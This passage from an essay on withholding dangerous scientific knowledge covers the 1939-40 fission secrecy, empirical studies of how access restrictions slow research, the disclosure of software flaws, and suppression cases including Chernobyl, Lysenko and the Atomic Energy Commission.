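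This advice might have silenced Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American policy in Vietnam. Most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that a wider vote might have supported him, and that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. The first reply is weak because one can justify almost any leak by choosing suitable voters. It is better to judge a leak by what the information lets people do. Ellsberg's documents helped citizens judge their government without giving anyone a new way to kill.

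### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Even a fair committee needs to know what effects publication would have. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a published result would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the result anyway.

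Two made-up cases show how much these factors matter. Imagine 100 attackers, each able to strike once. In the first case, the finding is a software flaw that 80 of them would discover on their own, and a repair would protect 90% of targets. In the second, the finding is a way to make a disease more dangerous that five of them would discover on their own, and the available defences would stop 30% of attacks.

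| Finding | Successful attacks if withheld | Successful attacks if published |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 80 | 10 |
| Disease | 5 | 70 |

In the disease case, the benefits of publication would equal the harms only if the defences stopped 95% of attacks. Software makers can often release a fix quickly, but a vaccine has to be trialled, manufactured and given to millions of people, so a biological attacker may have a long time to act before the defence is ready. This balance can change as defences improve, which is a reason to review secrecy regularly rather than close a whole subject forever.

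Shevlane and Dafoe find that people debating the publication of AI research have borrowed conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that the same may not be true of AI research.

### The physicists' attempt at secrecy, 1939–40

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces physicists' attempt to withhold dangerous findings to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled from the Nazis to England. In 1933 he began to look for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. He took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money and thought his reaction was unworkable, which was true of the form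 he then had in mind.

In January 1939, Szilard learned that scientists had split the uranium atom. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it prudent to play the idea down, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would work. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy.

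By mid-March the French and Columbia teams had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and the French had published. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for delaying publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but accepted the majority's view.

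Szilard's circle proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work. Even Bohr, who later campaigned for openness, agreed, although he doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

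Joliot refused to withhold his team's findings. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team feared that rivals would publish first and that the team would then lose funding for nuclear power research. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart reports that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the pact more plausible.

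Publication resumed in April, when the French printed an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Ministry about nuclear explosives. The French paper may have prompted them, but German chemists had discovered the splitting of uranium and were unlikely to ignore it for long.

A single refusal ended the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But Joliot's judgement was reasonable given what he knew. The French were thinking of a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, and were right that nobody would build one soon.

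A second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. With Europe at war, the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that read papers on fission for the journals and held back those with military value. It started too late to stop a June paper on element 93, which decays into plutonium. But by then physicists were withholding three findings that mattered more than the 1939 results: that carbon could serve in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, a new explosive material, and that a bomb needed only a feasible amount of a rare form of uranium. The last two led to the bombs that destroyed Nagasaki and Hiroshima, respectively.

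The carbon result is the withheld finding most likely to have made a difference. A reactor of this kind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project came to depend on heavy water, a scarce alternative from Norway.

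On one account, publishing Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, warned the army that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and some historians argue that officials knew purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive. If so, withholding the figure made little difference. The German project also had far less money and industrial support than the American one, so it might not have produced a bomb even with a better choice of material.

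An agreement to withhold findings can itself create an attention hazard, especially if a busy field suddenly goes quiet. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through American journals for responses to his work on uranium and found that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. The letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

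### Objections and replies

Szilard's colleagues objected that others would rediscover the secret, and physicists repeated the objection after the war. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes a group who submitted a book to a publisher in 1946 and insisted that any physicist could learn its contents by reworking an official report and the recent literature. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and others at Chicago had warned policy makers that many countries could build bombs if they obtained the material.

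The usual argument for withholding a finding that others would eventually make is that delay has value. Bostrom notes that research would be a waste of money if it did not make a discovery happen sooner, and that even a month could matter if defenders are racing to catch up. He also reports that the Soviet Union, which tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, would have needed only another year or two without its spies. This suggests that even much better secrecy would have caused little delay. The difficulty of producing the materials slowed other countries more than ignorance of the physics did, which is a reason to guard materials where possible.

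**Secrecy also keeps information from people who could defend against the danger.** Managed access, the release of sensitive results to vetted people on stated terms, is meant to avoid this. Szilard's plan was an early version, under which physicists in the cooperating laboratories would have kept reading one another's work. But somebody must guess in advance who will need the information, and a vetted list might have left out the theorists who undermined the 1999 assurance about black holes. Wider access also creates more copies that could leak. Publishing the existence and size of a danger while withholding the method is a partial answer, although with an idea hazard even that may reveal too much.

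**Officials can use secrecy to hide mistakes or protect their careers.** Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published Howard Morland's account of how the hydrogen bomb works, despite the government's opposition in court. Morland argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment avoid public scrutiny. He may have been right, but citizens could have debated nuclear policy without learning how the bomb works. Rules can reduce the abuse of secrecy by making it expire unless someone renews it and by letting an outside body read the files, but they cannot eliminate the abuse because the officials with the most to hide often control what that body sees.

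Nobody is a neutral judge of whether to withhold a finding. Scientists tend to think their own field deserves support, and officials gain status from secrets. Journal editors can agree on a standard, but an author can take a rejected paper to another journal or post it online. Bostrom suggests bringing in outsiders with less at stake. He also sees a danger, which he calls a norm hazard, in letting anyone make exceptions to truthful reporting. If scientists often excuse concealment for good reasons, they may weaken the custom of truthfulness on which all research depends. Publishing everything does not avoid the problem of bias, since it leaves the decision to whichever scientist is least worried.

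The objections are a better argument for narrow, temporary secrecy than for publishing everything. Anyone who wants to withhold a finding should have to justify it, and withholding a working method should require less justification than withholding evidence that a danger exists.

### When AI systems do the research

Some recent writers think artificial intelligence strengthens the case for restriction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, consider AI systems that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry them out with little supervision. They argue that dangerous work has until now required practical skills that are hard to learn outside a professional laboratory, and that AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrained people do without those skills. They call the problem "fundamentally asymmetric", because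 such systems could produce dangerous knowledge quickly and nobody could take it back once it had spread.

One proposal would let researchers use the most sensitive systems only through monitored connections, with identity checks and detailed records. Anyone who misused a system would immediately lose access. The proposal's proponents acknowledge the opposing view that restrictions concentrate power and that wide access may speed up countermeasures, but they think attackers may have the advantage in biology.

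The evidence is still limited. The paper cites tests from 2023 and 2024 in which general language models helped with biological weapons only slightly more than an internet search did, but those models are far weaker than current ones. All seven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could gain from rules that channel research through a few large providers. The paper also stresses that physical experiments remain slow and expensive even when ideas are easy to generate, which would slow attackers as well as honest scientists.

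If AI systems become able to work out a missing result when a user asks, withholding papers will protect less than it used to. Restrictions would then have to cover AI systems and the laboratories that carry out their instructions, as well as journals.

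## How much do secrecy and lost freedom slow research?

The cases for openness and for secrecy both depend on how much restrictions slow research. Polanyi thought central direction would bring progress almost to a halt, but he did not measure the effect. Economists have since studied several occasions when a law, a war or a company's licence terms changed what some researchers could read or use, while similar researchers' access stayed the same.

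They usually compare the two groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose papers in one group attract 20 citations a year before a restriction ends and 13 afterwards, while papers in an unaffected group go from 20 to 10. Both groups lost citations because papers age, but the first group ended up with 30% more than the comparison would predict. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the restriction had stayed in place, which nobody can observe directly.

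### Losing access to other people's work

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox switches genes off in chosen tissues, and Onco makes mice prone to diseases such as cancer. Academics who wanted a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit informal sharing with colleagues, and give the company rights to revenue from any product they developed. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice without royalties under a simple contract. Access to a third technique, Knock-out, did not change, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent.

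*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 130 papers that had introduced Cre-lox or Onco mice and to 2,041 papers about mice the agreements did not cover. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations give a rough count of later experiments. After a two-year allowance for new work to be published, citations to the papers on the freed mice were 30% higher overall than the comparison predicted. The gain was 22% in the first three years after that allowance and 43% in later years.

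Much of the growth came from people and topics new to a given mouse:

| Citations, by | New to the mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keyword | +26% | −7% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

In the right-hand column, only the change for journals was statistically significant at the 5% level. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that new keywords kept getting rarer for Knock-out mice but became more common for the other two kinds after the agreements. This is relevant to finding errors and unexpected dangers because an outsider may not share a field's blind spots. However, a newcomer who uses a mouse may not be checking anyone's work.

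In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the number of mice scientists created once they could earn less from them, though a defender of patents might expect one.

The main weakness is the small number of affected papers, only 28 of them on Cre-lox. Some of the increase may also come from laboratories that switched from Knock-out to Cre-lox mice, which would move citations from one group to the other without any more research being done. DuPont's terms made the mice costly to use but did not hide any results, so this evidence does not show how secrecy affects research.

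The First World War also cut scientists off from results in other countries. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies, and the boycott formally ended only in 1926.

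*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to study 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. It compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy side with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy side, against 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 a field like American biochemistry produced 33% fewer papers per scientist each year, compared with a field like American biology. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work also produced less research that later earned a Nobel nomination, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

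Iaria and colleagues concluded that scientists cited less of the enemy's newer research mostly because they did not know about it. Some may have read it and refused to cite it, since this was the period of the German manifesto that Merton described. But if refusal were the main cause, citations to the other side's pre-war papers should have fallen in the same way, and they did not.

The war is the harder problem, because it disrupted research in many ways besides delaying journals. Iaria and colleagues' result held when they compared scientists within the same field and alliance, allowed for each country's war deaths, and excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But they had no direct measure of other disruptions, such as the loss of graduate students to the army. The affected scientists also had not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost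 as quickly as before the war. Either a few years of isolation did lasting damage, or something other than access to journals was holding these scientists back.

The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Withholding only a handful of papers could therefore still cause a large loss, because the most dangerous papers may also be among the most useful. A censor also can't easily tell which papers will be the most useful, since Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% from citations up to the present day, which a censor wouldn't have at the time.

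### Secrecy and controls meant for protection

Unlike DuPont and the boycotters, the American patent office was trying to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. During the Second World War it issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, forbidding the inventors to disclose their work or apply for patents abroad. It lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended.

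Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that firms that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected kinds of technology until at least 1960. The orders also made the inventions harder to sell and harder for other inventors to build on. Secrecy therefore did more than delay research by a few years, since some firms avoided these technologies long after they were free to publish.

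In a 2019 version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. The difference in citations gives an idea of the size of secrecy's effect, but inventions from 1945 may also have been more useful after the war because they were newer.

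The patent office chose the inventions that mattered most to the war, and firms might have left these fields anyway once the government stopped buying so many weapons, although the Cold War soon revived that demand. Because of this selection, the comparison between affected and unaffected technologies is weaker than the comparison between mice.

Gross also found evidence that the secrecy kept sensitive technology out of public view. This gives some support to withholding, because it answers the objection that secrets always get out. But keeping an invention from the public is easier than keeping it from a foreign intelligence service, as Soviet spies showed by reporting on the British atomic project.

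A government can also control dangerous materials while leaving results open. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress then restricted who could work with pathogens that might serve as weapons, and laboratories had to document how they transported, guarded and used them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the new laws. After 2002, the field had more papers, more authors and more newcomers.

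It also got much less for its money. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* gives these figures from the study:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |

The number stayed the same for *Klebsiella*, the bacterium used for comparison. Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of the study, told the magazine Discover that the researchers she spoke to "all complained of the paperwork".

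But the laws coincided with a large increase in funding. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that one federal institute's budget for biodefence research rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year. If funding rises eightfold and the number of papers only triples, papers per dollar fall by more than 60%. That could happen without any new rules, because new laboratories take years to build and staff, and the best projects may already have had funding. The *Klebsiella* comparison rules out a general change in microbiology, but it would rule out an effect of the money only if spending on *Klebsiella* had grown as quickly. So the fall in papers per dollar probably overstates how much the rules slowed research.

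### Academic freedom across countries

These restrictions applied to particular materials, papers or fields, whereas academic freedom is broader, and a comparison group is harder to find for a whole country. In *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (2024), David Audretsch and colleagues compared experts' ratings of academic freedom with patents in many countries over more than a century. Greater freedom was associated with more patents and more later citations to them.

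This evidence comes closest to testing Sakharov's argument, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Countries also differ in their wealth, courts and newspapers, and statistical controls can only partly remove the influence of these differences. Growing industries may press a government to leave universities alone, so invention may be a cause of academic freedom as well as a result. Patents also mostly cover things that somebody hoped to sell, so they leave out other useful work, such as a scientist's warning that a reactor is unsafe, which may prevent a disaster and depends on the freedom to speak.

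### Publishing software flaws

Computer security offers the closest thing to measured evidence on the effects of releasing dangerous knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can either tell only the vendor, who may ignore it, or publish it, which helps attackers but also embarrasses the vendor into acting.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly vendors repaired flaws before and after the public knew about them. It uses records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from SecurityFocus, a security website. Vendors released repairs sooner once a flaw was public and when it was severe. The comparison is imperfect because people may choose to publish the flaws that a vendor has neglected, or those that are easiest to repair.

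A faster repair also does not guarantee fewer attacks. Imagine a flaw that 50 attackers would exploit if they knew about it. Left alone, the vendor takes 100 days to repair it, but publication cuts this to 40. A compromise is to tell the vendor privately and threaten to publish after 45 days, and suppose that the vendor just meets the deadline. Multiplying the number of attackers who know the flaw by the days before the repair gives a simple measure of exposure:

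| Policy | Exposure if 10 attackers find the flaw themselves | Exposure if 40 do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Publish at once | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tell the vendor, with a deadline | 450 | 1,800 |

Immediate publication speeds up the repair but still doubles the exposure when few attackers can find the flaw on their own. When most attackers can find it, secrecy is the worst policy because it mainly relieves the vendor of pressure to fix the flaw. The deadline gives the best result in both columns, but it is only slightly better than immediate publication in the second.

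AI systems that search programs for flaws could shift software from the first column towards the second, because more attackers would find each flaw independently. Defenders would then have less time, and keeping a flaw secret indefinitely would protect them less. The same systems might write repairs faster, which would lower exposure under every policy. But customers still have to install a repair, and the repair can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one. Total exposure therefore depends on how quickly the slowest customers install repairs, as well as on the vendor.

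Even in this favourable case, publication works by putting pressure on somebody who can fix the problem, and a new disease has no vendor.

### Why more research may not mean less risk

All of these researchers except Arora and colleagues measured papers, patents or citations. Their results strongly suggest that restrictions hinder research, and they support Polanyi's view that scientists work better when they can use one another's findings. But faster research may create dangers as well as remove them.

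Suppose that each year's research in some field lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by 2 in 10,000 through better protection and raises it by 3 in 10,000 through new methods of doing harm. The net effect is an increase of 1 in 10,000. If openness speeds up both kinds of research by 30%, the increase becomes 1.3 in 10,000. If the two numbers were swapped, the same openness would instead enlarge a net reduction in risk from 1 to 1.3 in 10,000. Speeding up both kinds of research equally therefore increases the size of the field's net effect, whether that effect is harmful or protective. The counts of papers and patents do not show whether openness speeds up protective research more than dangerous research.

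Publication counts may sometimes even point in the wrong direction. In the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber led a German team that developed poison gas. A count of publications does not distinguish a chemist who stopped publishing to make gas from one who stopped because his journals no longer arrived. Similarly, papers on anthrax can describe a vaccine or a better way to spread the disease. *Pathogen Security* reports Casadevall and Relman's concern that controls on pathogens could delay work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. They may be right, but a fall in papers per dollar does not show what the missing papers would have been about.

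A study of risk reduction itself would need to measure different things:

- how many accidents, attacks and near misses occurred, relative to how much dangerous work people did;
- how long it took to remove a danger after somebody noticed it;
- how many people gained the ability to cause harm, and how many gained protection;
- how all of these changed in a similar group whose rules stayed the same.

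Serious accidents are too rare for a study of ordinary size to show whether a rule reduces them. Suppose that a laboratory has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and that a new rule halves this rate. Researchers who followed 1,000 laboratories with the rule and 1,000 without it for ten years would expect five accidents in the first group and ten in the second. But even if the rule did nothing, chance would produce a gap of five or more, in either direction, about 31% of the time. For a catastrophe that happens once or never, researchers would have no rate to compare.

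Near misses are more common, but people have to report them, and openness affects what people report. Suppose an open laboratory has ten near misses and its staff report nine, while a secretive one has twenty and its staff report six. The open laboratory would look 50% more dangerous despite having half as many near misses. To compare the two fairly, outside inspectors or automatic sensors would have to count near misses in both.

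An agency could introduce a rule at randomly chosen laboratories first and send the same inspectors to all the laboratories. This would give much better evidence than comparing countries or decades. But the agency would still have to assume that whatever prevents small mishaps also prevents disasters. That is plausible for equipment failures such as a leaking valve. It is much less plausible for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who patiently collects published methods causes no accidents for inspectors to count.

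## What happened when research into a danger was suppressed?

Serious accidents are too rare to compare in large numbers, so most of the evidence on suppression comes from individual case histories. These can show who knew about a danger and why the knowledge didn't spread, even when it is uncertain whether sharing it would have prevented the harm.

### Chernobyl and its control rods

The Soviet Union chose the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, partly because its factories could already make the components. The first one started near Leningrad in 1973. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the accident there on the night of 29–30 November 1975. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down. In their hurry to restore power, the shift withdrew almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons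 and slow the reaction. Power then concentrated in a small part of the core, which burst a fuel channel and damaged nearly a hundred fuel assemblies. Radioactive material escaped, and nobody told the people living nearby.

The plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons programme under a deliberately uninformative name. The ministry investigated the accident itself. The Ministry of Energy was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but its staff could not join the inquiry or read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the next day and could not see the shift's log, because the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the Ministry of Energy. The official explanation was a factory defect in the fuel channel, and the inquiry's findings are still unpublished. A day after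 the accident, the government approved two more RBMK reactors for Chernobyl, one of which exploded in 1986.

Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, some by men with reputations to defend. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safety advisers confirmed the main point in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7. They found that the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why.

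The Leningrad inquiry led to some improvements. Designers added control rods and automatic controls, and a new rule required operators to shut the reactor down if they had the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods left in the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread and did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it.

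The reason was the design of the rods. Each had a section of graphite below the section that absorbed neutrons. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed the water aside, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Physicists measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which supervised the science behind the design, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous.

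In 1984 the chief designers told every plant with an RBMK that they intended to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely, so the effect was not a complete secret. But the limit never entered the operating instructions, nobody explained the danger to the operators, and the designers did not modify the rods. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was also too weak, because it would have let a reactor run with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

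Calculations made after the accident show how much the number of rods mattered:

| Equivalent rods in the core | Effect of pressing the emergency button |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly slows the reaction |
| About 15 | Slows it only a little in the first six seconds |
| About 7 | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

The operators could not easily check this number. The equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

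On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to bring it back to only 200 megawatts, not the planned 700. When they pressed the emergency button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and hundreds of thousands of people eventually had to leave their homes. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands.

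### How the blame moved from the operators to the design

In August 1986 Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov told a meeting in Vienna that an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff had caused the Chernobyl accident. They did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it in their first report.

Some Soviet experts already knew the official account was wrong. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, later chaired a Soviet commission that reopened the case. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only the one that involved the control rods. The same institute then prepared Legasov's report. Steinberg guessed that the weapons ministry had persuaded the government to protect the industry's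 reputation.

Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the reported surge from the figures released in Vienna, so they looked for a missing cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The managers of the design institutes still refused to give the reactor's records to Steinberg's commission, which reported in 1991. The commission found the records in a room at the Supreme Court, among papers used as evidence in the operators' criminal trial and still contaminated with radioactive dust.

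The IAEA's advisers published the commission's report as an annex to INSAG-7 and withdrew several of the charges they had repeated in 1986:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Revised finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
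| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They kept too few rods in the core | They did break this rule, but nobody had told them how dangerous that was |

INSAG-7 still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unplanned condition. Steinberg had worked at the plant, so he was not a neutral party.

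Suppression probably contributed to the disaster. Operators who knew that the emergency button could speed up the reactor would have had a strong reason to abandon the test. But the men at Leningrad also broke rules to keep supplying electricity, so knowing about the danger might not have been enough to stop the test. The designers could have corrected the rods without telling anyone. They knew about the fault for more than two years and did not act, yet the first safety upgrades began within weeks of the explosion. No outside body could make them act sooner, because until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

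### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

The Soviet government kept the reactor's faults secret, but it attacked genetics in public. In the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko promised to increase harvests quickly in a country that had recently suffered a famine. One of his methods was to chill moistened seed before sowing. He also claimed that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings, and he came to deny that genes exist.

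Other scientists saw the danger in building farm policy on these ideas. The plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov ran trials over several years and found that treating wheat seed this way barely increased yields. Nikolai Vavilov, a botanist who had built one of the world's largest seed collections, at first praised Lysenko's work but later defended genetics against him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and a court sentenced him to death for spying and sabotaging agriculture. The authorities reduced the sentence to twenty years, but he died in prison in Saratov in January 1943 after long starvation.

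Genetics survived in some institutes until the summer of 1948, when the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences met in Moscow with Lysenko as its president. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening address. A few geneticists argued back for a week. On the last day Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and several of his opponents recanted. Iosif Rapoport, who had discovered chemicals that cause mutations, refused and lost his post. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and removed genetics from textbooks. Lysenko kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev lost office in 1964.

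When the Soviet Union suppressed genetics, a leading school of the field lost its staff, its students and about sixteen years of work. The geneticists' expertise was also relevant to the newer danger of radiation. Scientists had known since 1927 that X-rays cause inherited mutations, but the Soviet Union was suppressing the study of heredity just as it began to build reactors and test nuclear bombs.

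The effect on food supplies is harder to establish. The main causes of the Soviet famine of 1932–33 were the seizure of grain and the forced creation of collective farms. Popular accounts sometimes blame Lysenko, but he was not yet powerful. Later harvests also depended on the weather, fertiliser and prices. The clearest practical failure was a campaign to plant belts of trees across the steppe. Lysenko advised planting seedlings in tight clusters because he believed that plants of the same species do not compete, and many of the trees died. Suppression had removed the people best able to test this bad remedy for the Soviet Union's existing farming problems.

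Physicists fared much better. Party philosophers also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics, and officials planned a conference for early 1949 that could have done to physics what the 1948 session did to biology, but they cancelled it. According to a story that people close to the bomb project told much later, its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, warned the security chief Lavrenty Beria that rejecting these theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin supposedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace, since he could always shoot them later. The story may be embellished. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

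The state allowed physicists this freedom because it needed their results, but the freedom did not extend to politics. Some physicists used their standing to help biologists. In 1958 Kurchatov's institute opened a department where geneticists could work outside Lysenko's control, and in 1964 Sakharov helped stop one of Lysenko's allies from becoming a full member of the Academy of Sciences. A dictatorship can protect a science it finds useful. Research on a danger is less likely to get this protection, because its results may be a reason to stop something the state wants.

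### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the United States made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst accident at a power reactor might kill 3,400 people. In 1964 the commission asked for a new estimate. Congress was about to reconsider a law that limited how much the industry would have to pay after an accident, and officials hoped that better safety systems would make the figures more reassuring.

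The damage estimates were higher than in 1957 because the new reactors were much larger. The Brookhaven team calculated that an accident could kill up to 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not publish the study. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the responsible congressional committee that the damage might be substantially greater than the 1957 report had estimated, but gave no numbers. Congress extended the law that year. The commission released the working papers only in 1973, when critics of nuclear power threatened to sue for them.

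No American reactor has had an accident on this scale, so withholding the study did not cause such a disaster. The calculation assumed that the safety systems and the containment building had failed, and the team could not say how improbable that was. Officials could have published the number of deaths together with these assumptions, though they had some reason to fear that newspapers would print only the number. Because they withheld the study, Congress decided how to share the cost of an accident without seeing the best estimate of its size, and critics later had good evidence that the commission hid bad news.

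John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the commission's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, where Gofman had led a programme on the biological effects of radiation since 1963. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American babies, before or soon after birth. Tamplin checked the claim and concluded that the true number was probably no more than about 4,000. By the two men's account, officials welcomed his criticism of Sternglass, but he refused when they pressed him to leave his own estimate out of the article and publish it separately, where fewer people would see it.

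Gofman and Tamplin then called for the legal limit on the public's average exposure to radiation from nuclear activities to be cut to a tenth. They argued that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, about 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year. The commission replied that reactors in practice exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit. Tamplin soon lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost his research funding and left Livermore in 1973. The commission denied punishing them. The motive is hard to prove because budgets were tight at the time, but both critics depended on the commission for their funding.

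In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that exposure at the limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's figure was about five times the committee's best estimate. But the committee agreed with them that the limit was needlessly lax, and the commission had already proposed much stricter rules for reactor emissions in 1971. The pressure on the two men did not stop the reform, perhaps because they could still publish, testify to Congress and talk to newspapers. Scientists outside the commission were also studying fallout. In 1974 Congress voted to divide the commission and give its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

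### Fukushima

In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In this case, the company that ran the plant had the crucial finding in its files.

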